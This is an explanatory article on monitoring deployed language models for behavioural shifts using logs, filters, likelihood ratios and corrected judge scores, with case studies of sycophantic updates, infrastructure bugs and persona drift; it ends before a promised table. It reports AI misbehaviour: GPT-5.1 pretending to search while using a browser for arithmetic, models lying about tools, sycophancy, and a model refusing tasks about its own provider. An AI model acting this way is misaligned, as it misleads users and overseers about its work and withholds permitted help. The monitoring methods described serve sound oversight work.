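# Estimating a deployed AI model's hidden behavioural state from its interaction logs

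## The problem of inferring a hidden state from logs

A large language model takes in text, computes how probable each possible next word fragment (token) is, and builds its reply by choosing one token after another. Companies that deploy these models, as chat assistants or as agents that search the web and edit files, keep logs of the inputs and outputs. The statistical problem is whether an operator can tell from these logs that a model has begun to behave differently, when the logs don't record what changed and every reply depends partly on chance. Engineers face a similar problem when they have to infer a machine's hidden wear from a noisy gauge. One family of methods they use, called filters, updates the probability of each possible hidden condition as each new reading arrives.

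Users interact with more than the model. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, lists the parts of a deployment: the model with its inference settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, which includes the users. A change in any of them can change what the system does. For example, an operator who rewrites a paragraph of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) changes the deployment, even though the model's weights stay the same.

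A log entry records one interaction: the prompt and its context, the reply, and any tool output or user feedback. For example, the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own operation, include the chat history sent to the model, with tool calls and their results, the messages returned, and the number of tokens. The standard makes message text opt-in, so an operator's log may well contain token counts but no message text. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call for logging much more, including the context as the software assembled it, every tool call with its result, and every retry, because the final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

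Even a complete log can lack a fact needed to judge an agent's behaviour. Huang gives the example of an agent at a telephone company that must never restore a line whose contract has ended. The log shows what the contract record contained, but that record may be out of date, so the log may not show whether the contract has ended. More generally, if two runs leave identical logs but a statement is true of only one of them, no method that uses the log alone can judge the statement correctly for both.

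The same prompt, sent twice, often produces two different replies, mostly because the software is designed to draw each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example with four candidate tokens, the most likely token has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 at temperature 2. A different token early in a reply changes the text that all later tokens depend on, and in an agent it may change which tool the software calls.

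Setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always takes the most probable token, does not remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load. Batch size alters the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token is most probable. With arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Live databases, retrieved documents and stored memories add differences that this fix does not remove.

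### From an interaction to a score

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, divides the interaction at step t, written X_t, into three parts: the prompt with its context (P_t), the reply (R_t), and any feedback that follows from the user, a tool or the environment (U_t). The reply is a random draw from a distribution Q_t, which depends on the prompt and the whole preceding history. Q_t combines the effects of the model, the rule for choosing tokens, the retrieval system and the rest of the deployment. Nobody observes Q_t itself, and the operator sees only one draw from it at each step, usually for a prompt that has not appeared before.

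Estimates of the hidden state have to take the interaction history into account because interactions depend on one another. A user who gets a poor answer rephrases, objects or gives up, so the reply affects the next prompt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models the user and assistant as a chain in which each prompt or reply can depend on everything before it. To keep the mathematics manageable, its main results assume that each prompt depends only on the last reply and each reply only on the last prompt. The same chain can describe several conversations with one user, so the dependence can carry over from one conversation to the next.

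Text is too rich for most statistical methods to handle directly, so Xie reduces each interaction to a numerical score S_t, computed by a fixed rule from X_t and the history. The simplest score is 1 if the reply has some property and 0 otherwise. In practice, the score usually comes from a judge, meaning a language model or classifier that scores log entries, and the judge makes errors too. Xie asks of the resulting stream S_1, S_2, and so on, "Has the system's behavior changed?", rather than the more familiar question of whether a given answer is good. Xie would build the statistics on the observable record first and treat readings from inside the model as an optional refinement, since these differ between models and are often unavailable in a deployed system. The article is a discussion piece without data, in which Xie argues that classical methods for detecting change suit deployed models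 but leaves open how well they perform there.

### Dispositions and hidden states

Here, a disposition is the probability that a model acts in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) study a similar concept, propensity, which is a systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour. They distinguish propensity from capability because more capability only helps, whereas a model can fail a task by having too much or too little of a tendency, such as risk aversion. They treat a propensity as a latent variable, a quantity inferred from behaviour rather than measured directly. They also warn against summarising a tendency as one overall rate, because that rate depends on the mix of situations tested.

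The rate of a behaviour measured from logs can change with the mix of conversations, even when the model's behaviour on each topic stays the same. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a classifier to look for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, in conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% where users pushed back against Claude's first answer and 9% where they did not. None of these figures can be treated as the single measure of Claude's sycophancy. Relationship questions made up 12% of the guidance conversations. If they had made up 24%, and Claude had behaved the same way on each topic, the overall rate would have been about 11%.

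A hidden state is an unobserved variable that summarises the model's current dispositions. In the simplest case it has two values, normal and shifted, and each value determines how likely each possible score is. The hidden state is a statistical tool and need not correspond to anything inside the model.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted such a variable to the output of real models. They put benchmark questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in a single long conversation, with earlier questions and answers kept in the context, and marked each answer right or wrong. For Claude's reasoning questions they settled on three hidden states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The chance of remaining in the same state from one question to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so average stays lasted roughly 16 to 45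 questions. They call the states "data-driven statistical constructs" inferred from outcomes, and resist interpreting the 16% state as a model that has lost track of the conversation.

The evidence for three states is thin. On questions the researchers held back from the fitting, the three-state model gave the actual outcomes a probability only about 1.2 times as high as a model with a single, constant state did. The single-state model predicted better for Claude's coding tasks and GPT-5.2's reasoning questions. A hidden state is worth including when it improves predictions of the scores. The researchers assembled these sessions from benchmarks, so we can't tell from them how often a hidden state would improve predictions in real traffic.

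### Three levels at which a state can sit

A hidden state may belong to the deployed version of the model, to one session, or to one agent with a lasting memory. Which of these it belongs to determines which log entries are evidence about it.

All sessions that run on the same model version share its behavioural state. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) recounts the best-known case, in which the company rolled back a newly deployed version of GPT-4o after sycophantic behaviour emerged in it. Such a shift reaches every user who has the new version, so every reply to any of them is evidence of whether it has happened.

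A session is one continuous conversation or agent run in which earlier turns stay in the model's context. A behavioural state can arise during a session and disappear when it ends. To test newer models, Anthropic gave them parts of real conversations in which an older Claude model had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic beginning makes it harder for the model to be frank later, which Anthropic compares to "steering a ship that's already moving". A state that arises this way does not carry over to other users' sessions, even those running on the same model version at the same time.

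An agent with lasting memory falls between the two. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software for agents that run for weeks or months and keep a durable state, whereas many current agents are bound to a session. What such an agent stores can change its behaviour long after the conversation it came from. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 105 scenarios where the memory held a personal preference, such as thrift or impatience, that was irrelevant to the task. In all eight, the preference affected the settings the agent used when calling its tools. The rate of degraded settings was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios to stress-test this failure, so the rates are little guide to how common it is among ordinary agents. The results do establish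 that two agents on the same version can have different dispositions that persist across sessions.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false claim in 2% of its replies in its normal state and in 6% after a shift. The score S_t is 1 for a reply that contains such agreement (a case) and 0 otherwise. At first, assume that the operator knows both rates, the judge makes no mistakes, the traffic mix (the proportions of different kinds of request) stays fixed, and replies are independent of one another given the state.

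The two rates are invented, but a threefold difference between versions is realistic. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less prevalent with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users, a three- to fourfold reduction. That improvement was deliberate, and an accidental shift for the worse might be much smaller.

Among 1,000 normal replies, the operator should expect about 20 cases. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.4, so anything from 11 to 29 is unremarkable. After a shift, the expected number is 60, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so the two states are hard to confuse. They are easy to confuse with only 100 replies, because the expected numbers are then 2 and 6. An operator who infers a shift from four or more cases in 100 replies will be wrong about 14% of the time, whether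 or not a shift has occurred.

A better method is to update the odds of the shifted state after each reply, using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A case has a probability of 0.06 in the shifted state and 0.02 in the normal one, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A reply that is not a case multiplies them by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, so it takes about 26 such replies to cancel one case.

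Suppose the operator initially gives a shift a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A single case raises that to about 3%. A run of 100 replies with six cases has a combined likelihood ratio of 3^6 × (0.94/0.98)^94, or about 14.5, which raises the probability from 1% to 13%. With two cases in the 100, the ratio is 0.15 and the probability drops below 0.2%. After 1,000 replies with 60 cases, the ratio is around 400 billion, but this figure depends heavily on the assumptions and would be much smaller if the judge made errors or the replies were not independent. A filter performs the same multiplication while allowing for the state to change between replies. Detectors such as CUSUM add the logarithms of the ratios and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

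The time needed to collect enough replies depends on whether the state belongs to a model version, an agent or a session. A busy service may collect 1,000 replies from one version within minutes, while a single agent that gives 50 replies a day needs twenty days. A session of 20 replies is too short. It will contain no cases 67% of the time in the normal state and 29% of the time in the shifted one, and even two cases multiply the odds of the shifted state by only about 4. Pooling the sessions does not help either. If one session in twenty is in the shifted state, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, and the two extra cases per 1,000 replies are well within normal random variation.

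Dependence between replies widens that scatter. Suppose the 1,000 replies come from 100 sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the scores of any two replies in the same session. The expected number of cases in the normal state is still 20, but the standard deviation grows from 4.4 to about 6.1. An operator who assumed independence would mistake some ordinary clusters for a shift.

The usefulness of inferring a hidden state in a real deployment depends on four questions. Given enough data, can the hidden states be distinguished by their effects on the scores? If so, how many replies pass between a shift and the alarm? How often does the alarm sound when the model has not changed, including when the users or the judge have? Would an operator do just as well by plotting a rolling average of the score?

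## What counts as a shift in disposition

A shift is a change in the distribution of a model's behaviour in the same kind of situation. Suppose the model shows some behaviour with probability d_k on requests of kind k, and these requests make up a share w_k of the traffic. The behaviour's overall rate in the log is then the sum of w_k × d_k over all kinds. A shift changes at least one d_k, but the overall rate can change just as much without a shift if the traffic mix changes.

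Suppose the assistant in the running example agrees with a false claim in 11% of its replies to users who have just disputed its answer, and in 1% of its other replies. If one reply in ten follows a dispute, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. If half of all replies follow a dispute, the overall rate rises to 6%. An operator who tracked only the overall rate would see the same change that the example attributes to a shift in disposition, even though the model's rate of agreement in each situation is the same as before.

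Xie defines a shift as a change in the distribution of the score given everything that came before it. The new distribution need not be stable, and the cause may be any part of the deployment, not only the model.

Whether a change in behaviour counts as a shift in disposition depends on what the "situation" includes. If it includes only the user's request, editing the system prompt causes a shift, because the same request now gets different replies. That definition suits an operator who wants to know what users are getting. The definition here also includes the system prompt and the tools, which suits an operator who wants to know whether the model has changed. It excludes the earlier turns of a session and an agent's stored memories, because the hidden state is meant to summarise their effect.

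A serving fault occurs when the software or hardware that runs a model corrupts its output, so the same input gets different replies although the weights are intact. The model's disposition has not shifted, but the replies may look just like those of a model whose disposition has. A filter will respond to both, so the operator has to find the cause by other means, such as sending the same prompts to another server.

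Lost capability is also different from a shift in disposition, but a log full of failures could come from either a model that can't do the task or one that can but doesn't.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A 2023 dispute concerned that last distinction. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both versions of each model received the same questions, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, so a change in traffic cannot explain the results. In the paper's first version, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

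But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have had a perfect score. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study from AI as Normal Technology, describes a further test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. The reply concludes that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of a loss of ability.

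In Chen and colleagues' revised study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This seems to contradict the reply, since a model that always guessed "prime" would get only half right. Most of the discrepancy comes from the composites, which Chen and colleagues drew at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and two-thirds are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. Someone who checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 84%, the same as the March version.

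The June version almost always answered "composite". Its responses averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 in March, because it had stopped writing out the steps the prompt asked for. Since it rarely attempted those steps, we can't tell from its answers whether it was still able to do them.

In the study's coding test, the same GPT-4 replies count as a decline under one score and an improvement under another. The share of solutions to 50 programming problems that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%.

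Running the same version of a model twice helps separate a shift from chance. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of 1,506 opinion questions in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions differed between the two months. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Each version was a fixed snapshot. For a developer whose software switched from one to the other, the change happened all at once on the day of the switch, even though the versions were three months apart. The study compares only these two versions, so it can't establish how ChatGPT's behaviour changed in between.

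### Two habits that arrived with updates

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a cleaner case because the company published the dates. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The company monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

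Before launch, the offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A monitor that scored the model by such ratings might have shown an improvement.

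The problem was not a lack of data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. Even if each user had received only one reply a week, the service would have produced 1,000 replies in under two seconds, which is enough to separate the two states of the running example.

For any one user, the rate stepped up and then stepped down about four days later. In the pooled log it rose gradually, because the share of users on the new version grew during the rollout. Using the rates from the running example, the pooled rate would be 3% when a quarter of the replies came from the new version, and 4% when half did. An operator who records the model version with each reply can score the two versions separately and recover the step. Sunday night's edit to the system prompt probably lowered the rate again before the rollback, without changing the model's disposition.

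A stranger habit built up over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. The company traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where one reward signal tended to favour metaphors about such creatures. Replies in that personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other replies.

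When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, mentions dropped. If its users had moved to the other personalities and the model's habits had stayed the same, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. That drop would reflect a change in the mix of system prompts. The rise between releases, however, was a shift in disposition. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. Over several months, these step increases look like a steady slope, but a filter that reads one week of logs will usually cover only a flat stretch or a single step.

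### Worse output from unchanged weights

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three infrastructure faults. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that the longest-lasting fault affected only a small percentage of requests at first. In spring 2026, users made similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these to a changed default setting, a bug and an edit to the system prompt.

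| Cause | Period | Where it applied | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | Sonnet 4, up to 16% of requests in the worst hour | Low plateau, then a rise from August 29 |
| Misconfigured servers | August 25 to 28, 2025 (Opus 4 and 4.1) or September 2 (Sonnet 4) | Some requests to these models | Brief episode |
| Compiler bug affecting the choice of tokens | Almost two weeks in late summer 2025 | Haiku 3.5 | Brief episode |
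| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default | Step up, step down |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code sessions resumed after an idle hour | A step in each such session |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Claude Code | Brief episode |

A fault that affects only some of a fleet's servers is easy to miss in the overall rate. Suppose the routing error had raised the rate in the running example from 2% to 6% on the requests it affected. Even in the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, the overall rate would have been only 2.64%. Grouping the log entries by server would show the full difference between 2% and 6%, if the operator had recorded which server produced each reply. Anthropic's bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the company found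 that the mixture of complaints did not indicate any single cause.

Anthropic confirmed that the 2026 incident did not affect its API, through which developers call the models directly. When the same weights behave normally in one product and badly in another, the cause is probably in the surrounding software or settings.

The timing was difficult for any monitor that assumes a single change. The first two problems overlapped from March 26 to April 7, both were over by April 10, and the third began six days later. A pooled measure of quality could therefore have fallen twice, recovered in two stages and fallen again within seven weeks. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The edit to the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal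 testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, found a change in Claude's behaviour by auditing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had gone from researching code before editing it to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although that account does not confirm every claim in the audit. The order in which an agent reads and edits files is a convenient measure because software can compute it from the tool calls without judging the quality of an answer.

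*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated user complaints about Codex, its coding agent, from around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug in how the system restricted the choice of tokens could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence, though it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to connect more tools, which changed the situations the model met. The engineers compared the raw tokens sent to the model over several months and found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools. They concluded that these did no harm, but an operator who assumes the input has stayed the same may have to check it at that level of detail.

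An unusual symptom, such as switching languages in mid-sentence, can be easier to detect than a modest rise in a common fault. It almost never occurs in the normal state, so a single case has a large likelihood ratio. However, it can be detected this way only if the operator has thought to score it.

### Drift within a conversation

A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation while its version and system prompt stay the same. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in its default role and while it played hundreds of characters, such as a bard or a ghost. The difference between the average activations in the default role and those in the character roles defines a direction, the "assistant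 axis". A model's position along this axis measures how close its internal state is to that of its usual assistant persona.

The researchers then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four domains. The tested models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models and with each of three simulated users. The position also affects behaviour. When the researchers kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far along the axis, harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

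It is less clear whether this drift is a persistent state or just a response to what the user is saying. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on that message, and less on where the model was before. If so, much of the drift is a change of situation, since a distressed user keeps sending distressed messages. The model may return to normal as soon as the user asks for a checklist. However, these regressions did not include the model's previous position as a predictor, so they do not rule out some persistence.

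A second experiment comes closer to testing for persistence, because it varied the history and kept the final request the same. In the first turn the model took on one of 275 roles and answered a harmless question, and in the second it received one of 440 harmful requests. The model's position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.52. Earlier turns can change how a model handles a given request, as Anthropic's tests with sycophantic conversation openings also suggest. But the role instruction was still in the context at the second turn, so the experiment does not show how long the effect would last after the user moved on.

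An average across conversations is a poor guide to how behaviour changes within one. Suppose that in each of 100 conversations, the rate of a behaviour jumps from 2% to 6% at a random turn between the first and the fifteenth. The average rate will rise almost in a straight line, although the rate doesn't rise gradually in any conversation. Telling a sudden change from a gradual one therefore has to be done with individual conversations.

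A change of topic can also look like a change of state. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a single 86-turn dialogue in which a model readily analysed outside companies but declared similar tasks unavailable when they concerned its own provider. Lee models the alternation as a switch between response regimes, and presents the variables as descriptive rather than as parts of the model. If the refusals follow the subject, the model had two stable dispositions throughout, one for each kind of request. A filter that ignored the subject would wrongly infer a change of state whenever the topic changed. To establish a shift, one would have to ask the same question about the provider at, say, turns 10 and 80, and compare the answers over many sessions.

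### Tool use, summaries and stored memory

Agents use up their context quickly because every file they read and every tool result adds to it. When the context is nearly full, Codex performs compaction: it has the model summarise the conversation, clears the context and starts again from the summary. Tibo reports that tests confirmed that performance declined as the number of compactions in a session grew. Within a session, performance would probably drop at each compaction, which the software can log. Across the service, it would decline gradually, because a growing share of sessions used compaction. If the rate in the running example were 6% in compacted sessions and 2% in the rest, and compacted sessions rose from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 2.4% to 2.8% without a new version of the model.

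The Claude Code bug of March 2026 had a similar trigger. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost the reasoning behind that step. As it continued working, it had less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The problem began at an identifiable moment in each affected session and lasted until the session ended.

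Stored memories can make a change in behaviour last beyond one session, as Dabas and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant preferences showed. OpenAI also reported that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase. If the software puts the memory into every context, the behaviour should change abruptly and stay changed until someone deletes the entry. If the software retrieves the memory only for certain requests, the behaviour will come and go with those requests, and the agent may seem to recover several times while the memory remains stored.

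These differences affect the transition model, the assumed rule for how the hidden state changes over time. In a simple two-state filter, the probability of leaving the shifted state after any one reply is 1 divided by the average number of replies the state lasts. A faulty version that stays in service for four days and gives 1,000 replies a day lasts for 4,000 replies, so the probability is 0.00025. For a conversational state that typically lasts five replies, it is 0.2. A transition model for the Claude Code bug would have needed two time scales, because the faulty software was in service for 15 days, while each affected session stayed affected until it ended.

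## How a logged reply becomes a measurement

A filter works on scores, so it can detect only shifts that change them. Software can compute some scores from almost any log, while others depend on a judge that reads the text and sometimes makes mistakes.

### What each kind of score can reveal

Reply length is the easiest score to compute, and it requires only a log of token counts. Length would have revealed the change in GPT-4's answers about prime numbers, but not whether those answers were right. In the running example, length is almost useless because agreeing with a false claim can take as many words as correcting it.

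Some refusals are just as easy to count. As Arnob (2026) notes in *LLM regression testing*, Anthropic's API returns "refusal" as the stop reason when a safety classifier declines a request. That marker reflects the classifier, which Anthropic can change without changing the model. When the model declines in its own words, there may be no marker, so counting those refusals requires reading the text.

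Records of tool calls show what an agent did, which may differ from the account in its reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The tool record shows the arithmetic, but detecting the pretence requires comparing that record with the reply. The record does not include actions taken outside the logged tools.

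Measuring habits such as sycophancy requires a judge, which can be another model. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Staff checked a small subset of the verdicts by hand, and the company warns that some may be wrong. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT logs. It found lying about tools, for example, in 207 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The logs excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, where the rates may differ.

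A judge can also read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This may reveal an intention that isn't visible in the reply, as long as the reasoning still reflects what the model does. The evidence that reading the reasoning improves estimates is weak. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations to predict rates of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

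User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to score. Arnob quotes Anthropic's account of its 2025 server faults, in which the company admits that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But complaints come only from users who notice a problem and report it, so they are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, especially for sycophancy, which users may like.

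### How a judge's errors distort the rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of other replies that it flags, and its specificity is 1 minus that rate. Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If p is the true rate of agreement with false claims, the judge flags 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) of all replies, or 0.05 + 0.75p. True rates of 2% and 6% therefore appear as 6.5% and 9.5%.

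Among 1,000 normal replies, this judge flags 16 of the 20 cases and 49 of the 980 other replies, so three-quarters of its flags are false. If the behaviour becomes three times as common, the number of flags rises by less than half, from 65 to 95. With a perfect judge, 1,000 replies at the shifted rate gave a likelihood ratio of about 400 billion in favour of a shift. With this judge, 95 flags in 1,000 replies give a ratio of about 700. Detection takes longer because each reply provides less evidence.

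For rarer behaviour, even a very good judge can produce mostly false flags. GPT-5.4's measured rate of calculator hacking was 35 per 100,000 replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand would add about 100 false flags per 100,000 replies, nearly three times the measured rate.

The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a human agree is a poor measure of the judge's usefulness here. The judge in the example agrees with a perfect human 94.7% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It is 0.36 for the first judge and 0 for the second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts and found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every one. On MT-Bench, a set of paired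 replies that experts have compared, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

### Correcting the rate

An operator who knows both error rates can undo the distortion. Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

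For the judge in the example, this is (observed rate − 0.05)/0.75, which turns 6.5% back into 2% and 9.5% back into 6%.

The corrected rate is much noisier than a rate from a perfect judge. In 1,000 normal replies, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.78 percentage points, and dividing by 0.75 raises it to 1.04. With a perfect judge, the standard deviation would be 0.44, so the operator needs about 5.5 times as many replies for the same precision. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge flags 40 of the 1,000 replies, the formula gives −1.3%.

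The error rates have to come from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judged replies and the labelled ones. They tested it on chatbot comparisons voted on by people, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to reveal a shift of 4 points.

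When the behaviour is rare, most of the uncertainty from labelling comes from the false-positive rate. If people label 1,000 random replies from the normal state, they'll find that about 20 show the behaviour and 980 don't. In the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, uncertainty about the false-positive rate then contributes about fifteen times as much as uncertainty about sensitivity, even though sensitivity is estimated from only 20 labels. Too few labels can make the corrected rate negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a judge's specificity for a film catalogue from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

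A change in the rate is easier to estimate than the rate itself. If the operator mistakenly puts the false-positive rate at 0.06, the corrected rates become 0.7% and 4.7% instead of 2% and 6%. Both are much too low, but the difference between them is still 4 points. A filter does not need the correction, because its emission model (the assumed probability of each score in each state) can use the uncorrected rates of 6.5% and 9.5% directly.

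All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates before and after a shift. An update can break that assumption even if the judge stays the same, because the new version may write in a way that the judge misclassifies more often. If the false-positive rate on the new version's replies were 0.08, the judge would flag 9.4% of them even if the true rate stayed at 2%, which is almost exactly what a real shift would produce.

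*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model's answers it grades. On biology questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity and false-positive rate differed by 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 and by 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the scores of both models being compared, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. An operator should therefore label some replies from each new version before trusting the correction.

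Asking the judge the same question several times cannot replace human labels. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models check each answer against a reference ten times. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that misread an answer once usually misread it again. Judges are less consistent on matters of taste. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Repetition can average out this inconsistency but not a steady bias.

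### Using a labelled sample to correct the rest

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate without estimating its error rates separately. The judge scores all the replies, and people label a random sample of them. The method then subtracts the average gap between the judge's scores and the people's labels in that sample from the judge's overall rate. In the running example, the judge flags 6.5% of all replies. If it flags 65 replies in a sample of 1,000 and people find 20 real cases in the same sample, the gap is 4.5 percentage points and the corrected rate is 2%.

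A refinement called PPI++ starts from the rate in the human labels and adjusts it by λ times the difference between the judge's rate on all replies and its rate on the human-labelled sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and in the example it is only 0.24.

The table compares the methods using formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its figures are for a hypothetical case in which the judge scores 100,000 unlabelled replies and another 1,000 that people have labelled. The last column gives the average estimate if the true rate rises to 6% but the operator still uses labels from before the shift.

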